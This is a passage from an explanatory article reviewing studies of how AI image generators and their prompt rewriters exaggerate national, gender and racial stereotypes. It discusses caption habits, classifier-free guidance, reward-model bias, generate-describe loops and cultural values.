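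The true exaggeration may be greater than measured. The team collected 20 real photographs per activity from Google and kept the five that CLIP scored as the best matches. If CLIP scores stereotyped pictures higher, these photographs were more stereotyped than ordinary life, which made the generated pictures look less exaggerated by comparison.

*Synthetic Fast Food?* (Kalpokas, Oksymets and Šalaševičiūtė, 2026) audited AI-generated pictures and texts about selected European states and found different stereotypes for east and west. The pictures and texts mostly portrayed Eastern and Central European countries as rural, traditional and often backward-looking. They portrayed Western Europe as urban but romanticised and full of history, which is also a stereotype, though probably a more flattering one.

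*Exposing Blindspots* tested five open models on subjects ranging from houses to chefs in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and found that the non-Western countries did not consistently look old-fashioned. Pictures of the United States leaned modern in all five models, as did pictures from prompts that named no country, which closely resembled the American ones. Only one model leaned clearly traditional for Kenya, and the results for China, India, Korea and Nigeria were mixed. Houses, landmarks and religious rituals usually looked traditional outside the United States, while clothing and sport looked modern almost everywhere. These measurements also rely on CLIP.

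Dai and colleagues ran their neutral prompts on OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, the newest commercial models in these audits. A judging model rated how stereotyped each picture was, from 0 to 5.

| Model | Average stereotype rating | Pictures matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 3.22 | 78% |
| Qwen-Image | 3.39 | 88% |
| GPT Image 2 | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 3.16 | 98% |

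GPT Image 2 followed its prompts almost perfectly and produced the most stereotyped pictures of the four generators. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average stereotype rating, but it returned no picture for 21% of requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions, so its average leaves out many of the riskiest prompts.

Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept the 1,831 in which Qwen-Image's neutral pictures leaned towards a stereotype, so these ratings don't measure how often an ordinary prompt produces one. Selecting scenes this way should make Qwen-Image look worse than its rivals, which makes GPT Image 2's higher rating more striking. Most of the scenes have nothing to do with nationality, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about how these models draw Mexicans or Nigerians.

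Progress on gender has also been uneven. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77% in the first two generations, rose to 81% in the third and fell to 70% in the fourth. The share of people whom their software classified as white rose from 57% to 62% over the four generations.

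## Why one symbol can fill almost every picture

Midjourney drew a sombrero or similar hat in 99 of its 100 pictures of Mexicans. Such hats are far rarer in ordinary photographs of Mexicans, so something between the photographs and the finished picture must make them more common. Captions, guidance and tuning for attractive pictures can each do this. Urman and colleagues found that prompt rewriting adds further symbols in some products, but Stable Diffusion draws very uniform pictures without it.

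### Captions mention what stands out

People rarely write down what they take for granted. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined captions in LAION, the huge collection of web pictures used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Captions stated the person's gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Across 62 occupations, the more women an occupation's pictures showed, the less often the captions contained a female word.

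People who describe pictures treat ethnicity in a similar way. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) counted racial words in captions that people wrote for COCO, a standard collection of photographs. The captions mentioned race for 0.54% of the people who appeared to be Black and 0.03% of those who appeared to be white, an 18-fold difference. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) found that Dutch and German describers called people white only to contrast them with someone of another ethnicity in the same picture, so the habit isn't limited to English.

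Nationality probably works the same way. A photograph of a man in a sombrero is much more likely to have the word "Mexican" in its caption than one of a woman typing in a Mexico City office, whose caption is likely to mention only a woman and a laptop.

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 photographs of people in Mexico show a sombrero. Captions call the person Mexican in 6 of those 10, and in 54 of the other 990. A generator then has 60 pictures captioned "Mexican" to learn from, and 6 of them show a sombrero. That is 10%, compared with 1% of all the photographs, even though every caption is true. These numbers are invented, and the studies above counted words for gender and ethnicity rather than nationality, so the size of the real effect is unknown.

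Having models write the captions may not remove the habit. The COCO study found no racial words in captions from several older captioning programs, but it found a few racial and cultural words in captions from newer programs, which had learned them from human captions.

### Guidance enlarges the difference

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the form of guidance that most diffusion generators now use. During training, the developer occasionally blanks out a caption, so the same network learns to predict noise both with a caption and without one. When the generator makes a picture, it produces both predictions at every step. The difference between them is the prompt's contribution, and guidance exaggerates it. Ho and Salimans accepted less variety in exchange for better individual pictures.

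An idealised formula shows what this exaggeration does to a symbol. Let p(x) be the share of all training pictures that are of type x, and p(x | prompt) the share among pictures captioned with the words of the prompt. The guidance strength is w. The generator then gives each type of picture this weight:

weight of x = p(x) × (p(x | prompt) / p(x))^w

A type's share of the output is its weight divided by the total weight. Suppose sombreros appear in 0.1% of all pictures but in 10% of those captioned "Mexican person". They are then 100 times as common under that caption.

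| Guidance strength (w) | Weight of pictures with sombreros | Weight of all other pictures | Share with sombreros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 54% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.81 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 99.9% |

At a strength of 1 the generator reproduces the captioned pictures exactly. At 2, a hat that one captioned Mexican in ten wears is on about 92% of the generated ones. (Ho and Salimans number their scale from zero, so a strength of 2 here is 1 in their paper.)

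Guidance favours the hat because it is rare elsewhere. A T-shirt that is equally common in both sets of pictures has a ratio of 1, so guidance doesn't favour it.

This is almost the same formula that Bordalo and colleagues proposed for human stereotypes. A guidance strength of 2 corresponds to the simplest version of theirs, except that the comparison is with all pictures rather than with other people. So guidance is at least one reason to expect a generator to exaggerate in a similar way.

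Real generators only approximate the formula. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that the results differ because the formula combines two sets of finished pictures, whereas a generator repeatedly combines two predictions about a noisy picture.

To work out what happens instead, they treat the pictures for one prompt as several separate clusters, and the pictures for a blank prompt as one broad cluster. In this model, guidance pushes each cluster further from the average picture, which exaggerates that cluster's distinctive features. It also pulls the output towards one prototype, the picture the generator would make if it started with no noise. This pull has a limit, so some variety remains however strong the guidance is.

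They tested this on several generators, including FLUX-Klein-9B. For one test, they chose prompts whose pictures split almost evenly between two options, such as a subject facing left or right, at a guidance strength of 1. They then raised the strength while reusing the same 512 samples of starting noise. The option shown in the prototype appeared in a growing share of the pictures, but the other did not disappear.

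If subjects face left and right equally often in pictures generally, the idealised formula would not predict this shift, because the ratio would be 1 for both directions. A real generator may therefore draw an ordinary feature more often than the formula predicts, and a distinctive feature less often than the near-total dominance the formula predicts. How often it draws sombreros depends partly on whether its prototype of a Mexican wears one. Dehdashtian and colleagues' early estimates from FLUX.1 show faint sombreros, which suggests that the prototype may wear one.

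*Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that its measures of variety fell when it raised guidance in Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 3.5 to 7.5. Under the idealised formula, even a guidance of 3.5 would put a sombrero in practically every picture of a Mexican.

### Tuning towards pictures that people like

Developers can refine a generator with a reward model, a program that scores pictures automatically. To build one, researchers typically show people several pictures generated from the same prompt, record which they prefer, and train the program to predict that choice. Developers can then use its scores to filter training pictures, adjust the generator, or pick the best of several results.

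Pushing a score too high tends to make pictures look alike. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls this "diversity collapse" and describes it as a known hazard of the method. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), researchers repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise the pictures' scores. When the scores were based on general taste, the pictures took on a generic, oversaturated "AI look".

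Reward models also favour some people over others. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise that would make a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" produce a person of a particular race and gender, for example an Asian woman. They then adjusted the noise to raise the picture's score, without changing the prompt or the generator. If the score measured only quality, this should have produced a better picture of an Asian woman.

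Adjusting the noise to raise the reward model's score often changed the apparent race of the person in the picture. With a reward model called HPS, 89.2% of people who started as non-White were classified as White afterward. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, while people who started as White overwhelmingly stayed White. Adjusting the noise to lower the score mostly left non-White people's race unchanged, which suggests that the adjustment process alone was not responsible.

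The same team had reward models score sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's race and gender. For prompts naming occupations, the models tended to give higher scores to pictures of whichever gender holds most of those jobs in the United States. A developer who selects pictures by such a score will make the usual kind of person for each job even more common. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) found gender and ethnic biases in the preference data used to train such models, so some of the bias probably comes from the raters.

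The experiment shows the direction in which these scores bias pictures, but not how much they have biased any commercial generator. Abdel Magid and colleagues altered one picture at a time in three fast open generators, and classified race with CLIP. Their prompts named occupations, not nationalities. For the prompt "a Mexican person", a score for how well the picture matches the words could be higher if the picture includes a sombrero, much as CLIP gave the picture with real elephants a higher score than a faithful picture of the Indonesian hand game. That is a guess, but developers who reward a good match with the prompt have reason to check it.

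### Do generators mirror their data or amplify it?

One reply to complaints about stereotypes is that a generator only mirrors the pictures people have put online. Testing this requires comparing the generator's output with its training data, but many studies have compared it with something else. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with real-world statistics. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that this comparison can't show whether the generator exaggerated its training data or copied data that were already skewed.

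Seshadri and colleagues compared generated pictures directly with training data. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 to generate pictures of people in 62 occupations from short prompts such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic", and collected training pictures whose captions named the same occupations. Then they measured how much further the generated pictures were from an even split of men and women than the training pictures were.

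At first the generator seemed to amplify the imbalance by 12.6 percentage points on average. But captions, unlike the prompts, often stated the person's gender or described the setting. Captions containing "president" also referred to presidents of companies and business associations, while the generator depicted heads of state. The researchers narrowed the comparison step by step.

| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Apparent amplification, in percentage points |
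|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.6 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.7 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 |
| Captions meeting both conditions | 4.4 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.7 |

For example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the generated pictures, which looks like strong amplification. But women were also 10% of the engineers in training pictures whose captions did not mention gender. The generator had reproduced the proportion in the pictures whose captions most resembled its prompt. The extra women were in pictures with captions such as "female engineer", which had taught the generator what to draw when a user asks for a female engineer.

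Guidance could produce the same gap. If half of all pictures of people show women, the idealised formula at a strength of 2 also turns 25% into 10%. The best evidence that captions were the main cause here is the last row of the table, where prompts matched captions and almost no amplification remained. Even among matching captions without gender words, amplification was only about 2 points. But some amplification remained in the earlier comparisons, especially for prompts beginning "A portrait photo of", where it was still nearly 9 points after the researchers had applied both conditions.

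We can't infer much about national symbols from a study that finds little amplification of gender. If women appear in half of all pictures, a caption can at most double how often they appear, because they can't appear in more than 100% of pictures. The sombrero in the earlier example was 100 times as common as usual. Guidance therefore has far more room to exaggerate how often a sombrero appears than how often women do.

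*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) gives more evidence that models mirror their training data. The researchers used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of about 200 million people in a 400-million-picture version of LAION, then counted how often men and women appeared beside particular words. A straight-line formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion.

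That is a close link between data and output, but the generator could still be amplifying imbalances in the data. If it doubled every imbalance, a straight line would still fit perfectly, with a steeper slope.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) compares 10,000 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion XL from the prompt "a photo of a person" with 88,714 pictures from LAION-5B, which the paper gives as the generator's training data. It found differences in both directions.

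| | LAION-5B sample | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| White | 63% | 47% |
| Male | About half | 65% |

The generator drew more men than the sample contained, but fewer White people. A third of the people it drew were Black, while only 3% were Asian. AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the training data cannot fully explain the generator's biases.

Seshadri and colleagues' objection applies here too. The sample covers people in LAION-5B generally, not just those whose captions say little more than "a person". If photographers' captions use "person" more often for men than for women, the generator could be copying that subset accurately. The comparison is good evidence that the output differs from the data as a whole, but weaker evidence that the generator added the difference. Either way, the fall in the White share is hard to reconcile with the idea that generators simply exaggerate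 whichever group is already the majority.

The generator also narrowed the range of appearances within groups. AlDahoul and colleagues found that nearly all the Middle Eastern men it depicted had beards, brown skin and traditional clothes. Counting how many people of each race appear would not reveal this.

Roos and colleagues suggest that the same trained model can reduce or amplify the bias in its training data, depending on its settings. They trained small generators on data with a known bias, such as faces in which most young people were women and most old people were men. The generated pictures followed this pattern less often than the training pictures did at low guidance and with few steps, and more often at high guidance.

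In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men in pictures for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" also varied with the number of steps the generator took, from 94.9% to 98.7%. Beyond a certain number, extra steps did not improve the pictures but continued to increase the share of men. Roos and colleagues did not measure how biased the training pictures of lawyers were, so it is unclear which number of steps reflects the data most faithfully.

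These studies support a weak version of the mirror argument. Most of what a generator associates with a word comes from its training pictures, and short prompts can make it seem to amplify those associations more than it does. But it mirrors captioned pictures, which already overstate whatever people think worth mentioning, and developers then choose how much guidance to apply. A generator could therefore still show Mexicans in sombreros even if the developer's photographs represented them quite accurately.

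### A hundred rounds of drawing and describing

Small preferences have much larger effects when a system's output becomes its next input. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, *Patterns*, 2025) describes an experiment that connected Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture, LLaVA described it in no more than 50 words, and the generator drew the next picture from that description alone. The researchers ran 100 deliberately varied prompts at each of seven settings for the randomness of LLaVA's wording, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

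The runs drifted away from their original subjects. One began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a military crisis, moved to people reading in a library, then to the library's architecture, and ended with a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, cities at night or palaces. Hintze and colleagues call the result "visual elevator music" and sort the endings into 12 recurring motifs.

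The number 12 is a rough estimate. It comes from an algorithm that sorts descriptions into groups, with a rule of thumb for choosing how many groups. The same procedure produced between 14 and 20 groups when applied to each randomness setting separately, and the combined collection should contain at least as many groups as any of its parts. Some of the motifs are also broad, such as "domestic scenes and food imagery". The convergence is more convincing, because pictures from unrelated prompts and different settings ended up much alike.

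The pictures again gathered into clusters when the researchers paired each of four generators with each of four describing models and ran each pair 40 times. The clusters varied a little from one pair to another. The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from round to round, and the choice of generator accounted for 0.2%. Some runs of 1,000 rounds mostly kept producing the same kind of picture as at round 100, occasionally switching to another motif. The researchers did not analyse these longer runs systematically.

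Hintze and colleagues compare the loop to experiments in which people pass on a story or drawing from memory, one after another. Over time, the story changes to fit what the participants already expect. Similarly, the loop shows what a pair of models produces by default once the original request is lost. The researchers suspect that the motifs reflect the many stock photographs and tourist pictures in the training data, but they did not examine the data.

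Ordinary use is different because the user's prompt doesn't disappear. Suppose that in each round a picture of something else has a 5% chance of turning into a lighthouse, and a lighthouse has a 0.5% chance of turning into something else. Someone who makes one picture gets an unwanted lighthouse 5% of the time. After 100 rounds, about 91% of runs show lighthouses. The preference is the same in both cases, but the loop applies it a hundred times, and nobody corrects the picture when a prime minister turns into a lighthouse.

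The set-up may also have encouraged dramatic images. LLaVA had to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which seems likely to favour storms and palaces over offices. The 50-word limit also forced it to leave out most of each picture. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models have strong common preferences, but a poor guide to how often a single request will produce a cliché.

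Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, built a similar loop to study people rather than scenery. Some runs began with a prompt such as "a person feeling happy" or "a person doing sports", and others with a real photograph. The researchers told the describing model to focus on the emotion or activity, and stopped each run once successive descriptions or pictures were nearly the same. The original subject was therefore much more likely to stay in the picture than the prime minister in Hintze and colleagues' study.

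The people in the pictures still changed. They became younger in runs about both activities and emotions, and more of them looked female, mainly in the runs about emotions. A likely reason is that a description focused on happiness includes little about the person's age or gender, so the generator has to supply them again in the next round. Dogan and colleagues also found that the describing model sometimes identified an emotion or activity from hair or background rather than from the face or body.

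The drift towards women is the opposite of what AlDahoul and colleagues found for "a photo of a person", where 65% of the people were men. The studies used different methods, but the contrast suggests that when a prompt leaves out details, the person who appears depends on the remaining words rather than on a single default. "Happy" seems to produce a different person from "person" alone.

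## How hidden rewriting and the prompt's language add national symbols

When Urman and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia", a language model expanded the request before the image model received it. The rewritten prompt described a politician in a dark suit in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala on a eucalyptus tree in the foreground. An image model that follows this prompt will draw the koala, even if its training captions were balanced and its developers kept guidance low.

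To find out what this hidden step adds, Urman and colleagues built WORLDVIEW, a collection of 8,960 prompts. They started with 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a couple" or "a living room", in 14 areas ranging from housing to policing. They first submitted each prompt without naming a country. Then they added a place and translated the prompt into a language spoken there, so the request for a living room in Italy was in Italian. The collection has 15 languages and 31 combinations of language and place, including Switzerland in German, French and Italian.

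The researchers collected rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3 in January 2025, and from Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in March and April 2026. They could choose the rewriter for GPT-Image-1.5 and used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI language model.

### How far a country's name moves the prompt

The researchers use the term markedness for how much a place changes the rewritten prompt. A program compares the rewritten prompt for a subject in a particular place with the rewritten prompt for the same subject without a place, and computes a similarity score:

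markedness = 1 − similarity score

Two identical texts have a markedness of 0. The researchers averaged the results over all the prompts for each place.

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. Britain came next, at 0.24 to 0.35, followed by Germany. The highest score was 0.47, for DALL-E 3's rewriting of prompts about Finland written in Finnish, and places in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. So when a prompt names no country, the rewritten version most resembles the one the same system produces for the United States.

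Language may explain part of this, because the prompts without a country were in English, as were those for the United States and Britain. GPT-Image-1.5 also left about half of its rewritten prompts in other languages, which the researchers machine-translated before comparing them. But Germany scored low with German prompts, so language probably doesn't explain all of it.

This result is compatible with the American flags in all 100 of Midjourney's pictures of "an American person", because markedness measures how far the text moves from the default, not whether it contains a national symbol. Midjourney is also a different system. The default can also contain clichés. For example, Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset.

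### Snow, chalets and pyramids

A Finnish street should differ from an American one, so high markedness is not a fault in itself. Urman and colleagues therefore also measured whether the rewriters used a narrow set of words for each place.

They listed the words that each rewriter had added and removed the names of countries, cities, languages and famous landmarks. Each remaining word received a high score if the rewriter often added it for one place and seldom for others. They then computed two shares:

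- Prevalence is the share of the different words added for a place that are distinctive, meaning that they score above a cut-off set separately for each system.
- Spread is the share of prompts for that place that contain at least one of its ten highest-scoring words.

flattening score = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Swiss and Nordic places had the highest flattening scores. Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5, and all three Swiss versions scored above 0.48 in every system. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

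The table gives words that appear among the ten most distinctive in all three systems.

| Place and language of the prompt | Words on all three lists |
|---|---|
| Finland, in Finnish | snow, pine, forest, Nordic |
| Switzerland, in German | chalet, alpine, snow, meadow |
| Egypt, in Arabic | pyramid, palm, desert, galabeya (a long robe) |
| Mexico, in Spanish | papel picado (cut-paper bunting), tacos, colonial |
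| India, in English | kurta, sari, rickshaw, marigold |
| Britain, in English | Union Jack, double-decker, telephone |
| China, in simplified Chinese | skyscraper |
| United States, in English | suburban |

The sombrero is on Mexico's lists for DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 but not for GPT-Image-1.5. China's entry is short partly because GPT-Image-1.5's list for it contains noise, such as the words "information", "tidy" and "see", which look like leftovers from translation. DALL-E 3's list for China has the names of six ethnic groups, including Han, Uighur and Zhuang, so the rewriter was also adding variety there.

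These words turned up in prompts that had nothing to do with scenery or tourism. GPT-Image-1.5's rewriter added snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif to a prompt for a lawyer in Finland. DALL-E 3's rewriter turned a prompt for a person doing sports in Egypt into a description of a runner beside the Nile in Cairo with the pyramids looming behind, although the pyramids are several kilometres from the river.

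Urman and colleagues argue that a place is flattened only if both prevalence and spread are high, but their flattening score is a simple average of the two, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. For Swiss and Nordic places, distinctive words made up only 15 to 22% of the different words added (the prevalence), while spread was 77 to 96%. A place with a prevalence of 18% and a spread of 92% scores 0.55, the same as a place with 55% for both. The researchers say they preferred the simple average to the geometric mean because the simple average penalises lopsided results, but it is the geometric mean that does this, and it would give the first place only 0.41.

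The main finding holds despite this problem, because spread alone is good evidence of flattening. If the rewriter adds a word such as "chalet" or "alpine" to nearly every prompt about Switzerland, including those on politics and advertising, its portrayal of Switzerland is narrow. A low prevalence means only that the rewriter also adds many ordinary words. The Swiss results are also striking because three Swiss versions and Austria share many words, which should have made each word look less distinctive.

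The paper's scores don't fit well with its conclusion that non-Western places are the ones rewriters compress into narrow vocabularies. Finland and Switzerland, both rich European countries, scored high, while several Arabic-speaking places had high markedness but only moderate flattening. The abstract refers to both non-Western and non-English-speaking places, which fits better, although Germany and Romania were among the least flattened. Tourism may partly explain the high scores for Finland and Switzerland, because much English writing about Lapland or the Alps is probably for visitors.

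### Sending both versions to the same generator

In the three commercial systems, 33 to 46% of the words that best distinguished a place's pictures were also among the most distinctive words in its rewritten prompts. This overlap doesn't show that the added words changed the pictures, because the image model might have drawn those things anyway.

To separate the two causes, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts themselves, FLUX.2-dev and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. The rewritten prompts came from GPT-Image-1.5, and all other settings stayed the same. Another model described every picture, and the researchers calculated flattening scores from the descriptions.

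| Place | Stable Diffusion XL, original | Stable Diffusion XL, rewritten | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Britain | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

These scores add prevalence and spread instead of averaging them, so some exceed 1 and none can be compared with the scores for the rewritten prompts above. Flattening rose in all eight comparisons, but Britain accounts for about half of the average increase in Stable Diffusion XL and about four-fifths in FLUX.2.

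The effect is clearer in individual words. When the prompts for FLUX.2's British pictures were rewritten, the share of picture descriptions that mentioned the Union Jack rose from 12% to 40%, and the share that mentioned rain rose from 0 to 9%. For Australia, "desert" rose from 0 to 14%, and for the United States, "suburban" rose from 2% to 13%. The generator was the same, so the rewritten prompts must have caused these changes.

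India is a partial exception. Both generators already drew Indian clichés such as bindis, dhotis and curry when given the original prompts. Rewriting added others, including marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (decorative floor patterns). It also removed some details. In descriptions of Stable Diffusion XL's Indian pictures, "doorway" fell from 20% to 6% and "unpaved" from 7% to 0%. The rewriter seems to have partly replaced a poor, dusty India with a festive one, which may please more people but is still a stereotype. FLUX.2 also drew British kilts and Gothic cathedrals without rewriting.

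The main limit of this experiment is that it covers only four places, all with English prompts. The researchers wanted to avoid the separate effects of language, but this left out the places with the highest flattening scores. They later ran a smaller test on Switzerland, giving the generators prompts in German, French or Italian, then in English, then in English after rewriting. Rewriting the English prompts added fondue and lederhosen, though lederhosen belong more to Bavaria and Austria than to Switzerland. Changing only the language added assorted objects such as billboards and stovetops. This supports the main result for one more country.

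The experiment also doesn't show how many of the symbols in ChatGPT's or Gemini's pictures come from rewriting, because the researchers used open generators and a small rewriter they chose themselves. A company could use a different rewriter in its products. The audit of rewritten prompts also has gaps in its data. For example, DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about China, so its Chinese results contain little about politics.

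### Traditional clothes for cooking and football

Urman and colleagues describe rewriting as a previously undocumented cause of stereotyping. Alsudais had already found signs of it in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025), but without an experiment that could isolate the cause. Alsudais had DALL-E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro draw people of 206 nationalities cooking at home, drinking coffee in a coffee shop, jogging, playing football in a park and working on a laptop. Each system made one picture of each nationality doing each activity, for 2,060 pictures in total.

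People wore traditional clothes in 28.4% of the pictures overall, but in 70% of those for the Middle East and North Africa and 65% of those for South Asia. In WORLDVIEW, Switzerland and Finland had the worst results, but the two studies measure different things. A rewriter may add snow to pictures of Finland while the people in them still wear ordinary clothes.

DALL-E 3 often added the word "traditional" when it rewrote Alsudais's prompts. The word appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts that produced pictures with traditional clothes, and in 16.6% of the others. When Alsudais asked for a Saudi couple cooking, the rewritten prompt included "traditional Saudi Arabian attire". In the rewritten prompt for one football picture, the players were "dressed appropriately for the sport, while also reflecting their cultural context". Alsudais judged the clothes in the resulting picture both traditional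 and impractical.

The gap between 50.3 and 16.6% overstates the connection, because the rewriter used "traditional" far more for some activities than for others. The word appeared in 88% of the rewritten cooking prompts, where it could describe the food or kitchen, but in only 1% of those about working on a laptop. Cooking pictures also had the most traditional clothes. If the word had no connection with clothes within any one activity, and DALL-E 3's rates of traditional dress matched the average of the two systems, the mix of activities alone would produce a gap of about 39% against 22%, or half of what Alsudais found.

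Gemini's programming interface did not reveal rewritten prompts, so nobody outside Google could check them for the word. Gemini drew traditional clothes in 26% of its pictures, compared with 31% for DALL-E 3, but it more often put people in clothes impractical for sport (18% compared with 14%).

The study also tested three programs that score how well a picture matches its prompt, including CLIP. When the prompt named a country, all three gave higher average scores to pictures with traditional clothes. GPT-4.1 mini gave them an average of 80 out of 100, compared with 74 for the others. When Alsudais removed the country's name from the text, GPT-4.1 mini and the third program gave higher scores to the pictures without traditional clothes, while CLIP's results were mixed. Developers who tune a generator with such scores could therefore be rewarding traditional clothes. However, the two groups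 of pictures came from different mixes of countries, which could explain some of the difference.

### When the language is itself a cue

A Finnish prompt for a picture of a German contains two national cues, the word for "German" and the Finnish language itself. *SoS*, short for Surface over Semantics, measures which has more influence. It tested seven open models with prompts in 14 languages for images of people from 171 national and cultural groups. The prompts were plain, such as "A photo of a German person", and native speakers provided or corrected the translations.

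For each picture, the researchers calculated two similarity scores, one with the average of all pictures of the requested group and one with the average of all pictures from prompts in the same language:

score = similarity to the group's average − similarity to the language's average

Suppose a picture of a German, requested in Finnish, has a similarity of 0.70 to the average picture of Germans and 0.75 to the average picture from Finnish prompts. Its score is −0.05, meaning the language influenced the picture more than the requested nationality did. To check the score, three people with Chinese, German and Indian backgrounds chose the culture that best fitted each of 450 pictures. Their majority choice agreed with the score for 74% of the pictures, and for 95% of those where the score showed that the language had more influence.

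Six of the seven models had a negative average, the lowest being Stable Diffusion XL's at −0.048. AltDiffusion, which was trained on several languages, averaged 0.05. But even AltDiffusion tended to follow the language rather than the request when prompts were in Hindi, Amharic or Finnish, which its training had not covered. This is probably because a model can recognise a language without understanding the sentence, so it draws what usually accompanies that language. For example, a Finnish prompt asking for a German can produce a snowy Finnish forest.

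This also explains why the results are not always national stereotypes. FLUX.1's pictures from Chinese prompts contained many recognised clichés about China, and more than a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts had arid, sandy or bushy scenery. But nearly a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures from Chinese prompts included blood. Its successor, Kandinsky 3, often produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes from prompts in Hindi, Arabic and several other languages. These look more like errors in processing the prompt than stereotypes of China or India.

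All seven are older models that received the user's words directly. Commercial systems can avoid the problem by translating the prompt first. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, regardless of the language Urman and colleagues used. The rewriting step that added snow to prompts about Finland also translated Finnish prompts into English for the image model.

### Country names change costumes more easily than values

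In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language and country also affect how people treat each other in pictures. They wrote prompts that don't specify this, such as a teacher and students communicating in a classroom. The picture could show the teacher lecturing while the students wait for permission to speak, or leaning in to listen to one of them.

The test has 960 such scenes, 160 for each of six contrasts in values described by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. The contrasts include hierarchy against equality, individual choice against duty to a group, and enjoyment against restraint. Six recent systems, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2, generated the scenes from English and Chinese prompts, with and without an instruction to set the scene in China or the United States. The three commercial systems also received prompts in Hindi and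 Thai.

Three AI models looked for visible evidence of each value in every picture, and at least two had to agree before it counted. For hierarchy, the researchers calculated:

score = (pictures showing only hierarchy − pictures showing only equality) / pictures showing either or both

Scores run from −1, where all the relevant pictures favour equality, to 1, where all favour hierarchy. The six systems scored between −0.79 and −0.60. Pictures from all six also favoured enjoyment over restraint, with scores between 0.53 and 0.80.

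Changing the prompts from English to Chinese changed each average score by at most 0.09. Changing the setting from the United States to China had a larger effect. It raised the hierarchy score by 0.31 with English prompts and 0.28 with Chinese ones, and lowered the individualism score by 0.22 and 0.18, respectively. Most scores kept the same sign, so pictures set in China usually scored towards equality too, but less strongly.

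In one of Nano Banana 2's pictures set in China, a guest bows slightly and offers a gift with both hands to an older man in a Zhongshan suit, the buttoned jacket associated with Mao. When the prompt named no country, the same system drew the guest and host talking face to face. Naming the country changed both the manners and the clothing, and the bow and two-handed offering may be as stereotyped as the suit.

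Lyu and colleagues compare the scores with national surveys, in which China ranks much higher than the United States on acceptance of hierarchy. The surveys don't give a correct score for these pictures, because a national average is a poor guide to how one teacher treats one student. The systems' shared preference also isn't simply American, since the pictures lean slightly towards care and quality of life, while Americans score fairly high on achievement and competition in the surveys.

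Rewriting a prompt can change the values an image expresses as well as its scenery. One prompt described a person who had chosen between a family celebration and an enjoyable plan of their own, but didn't say which they chose. The rewriter for HiDream-O1, an open model, turned this into a joyful person on a mountain summit and left out the family. Given the original prompt, the model had drawn a picture that favoured the group. The effect of rewriting can also differ between models. It shifted HiDream-O1's images towards a need for certainty and FLUX.2's towards tolerance of uncertainty.

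These scores depend on AI judges that miss a lot. In a check on 20 pictures, five human reviewers found evidence of a value in 97 cases, but the AI judges recognised only 52 of them. The broad agreement between six systems is therefore more convincing than the small differences between them.

### Which national details are useful

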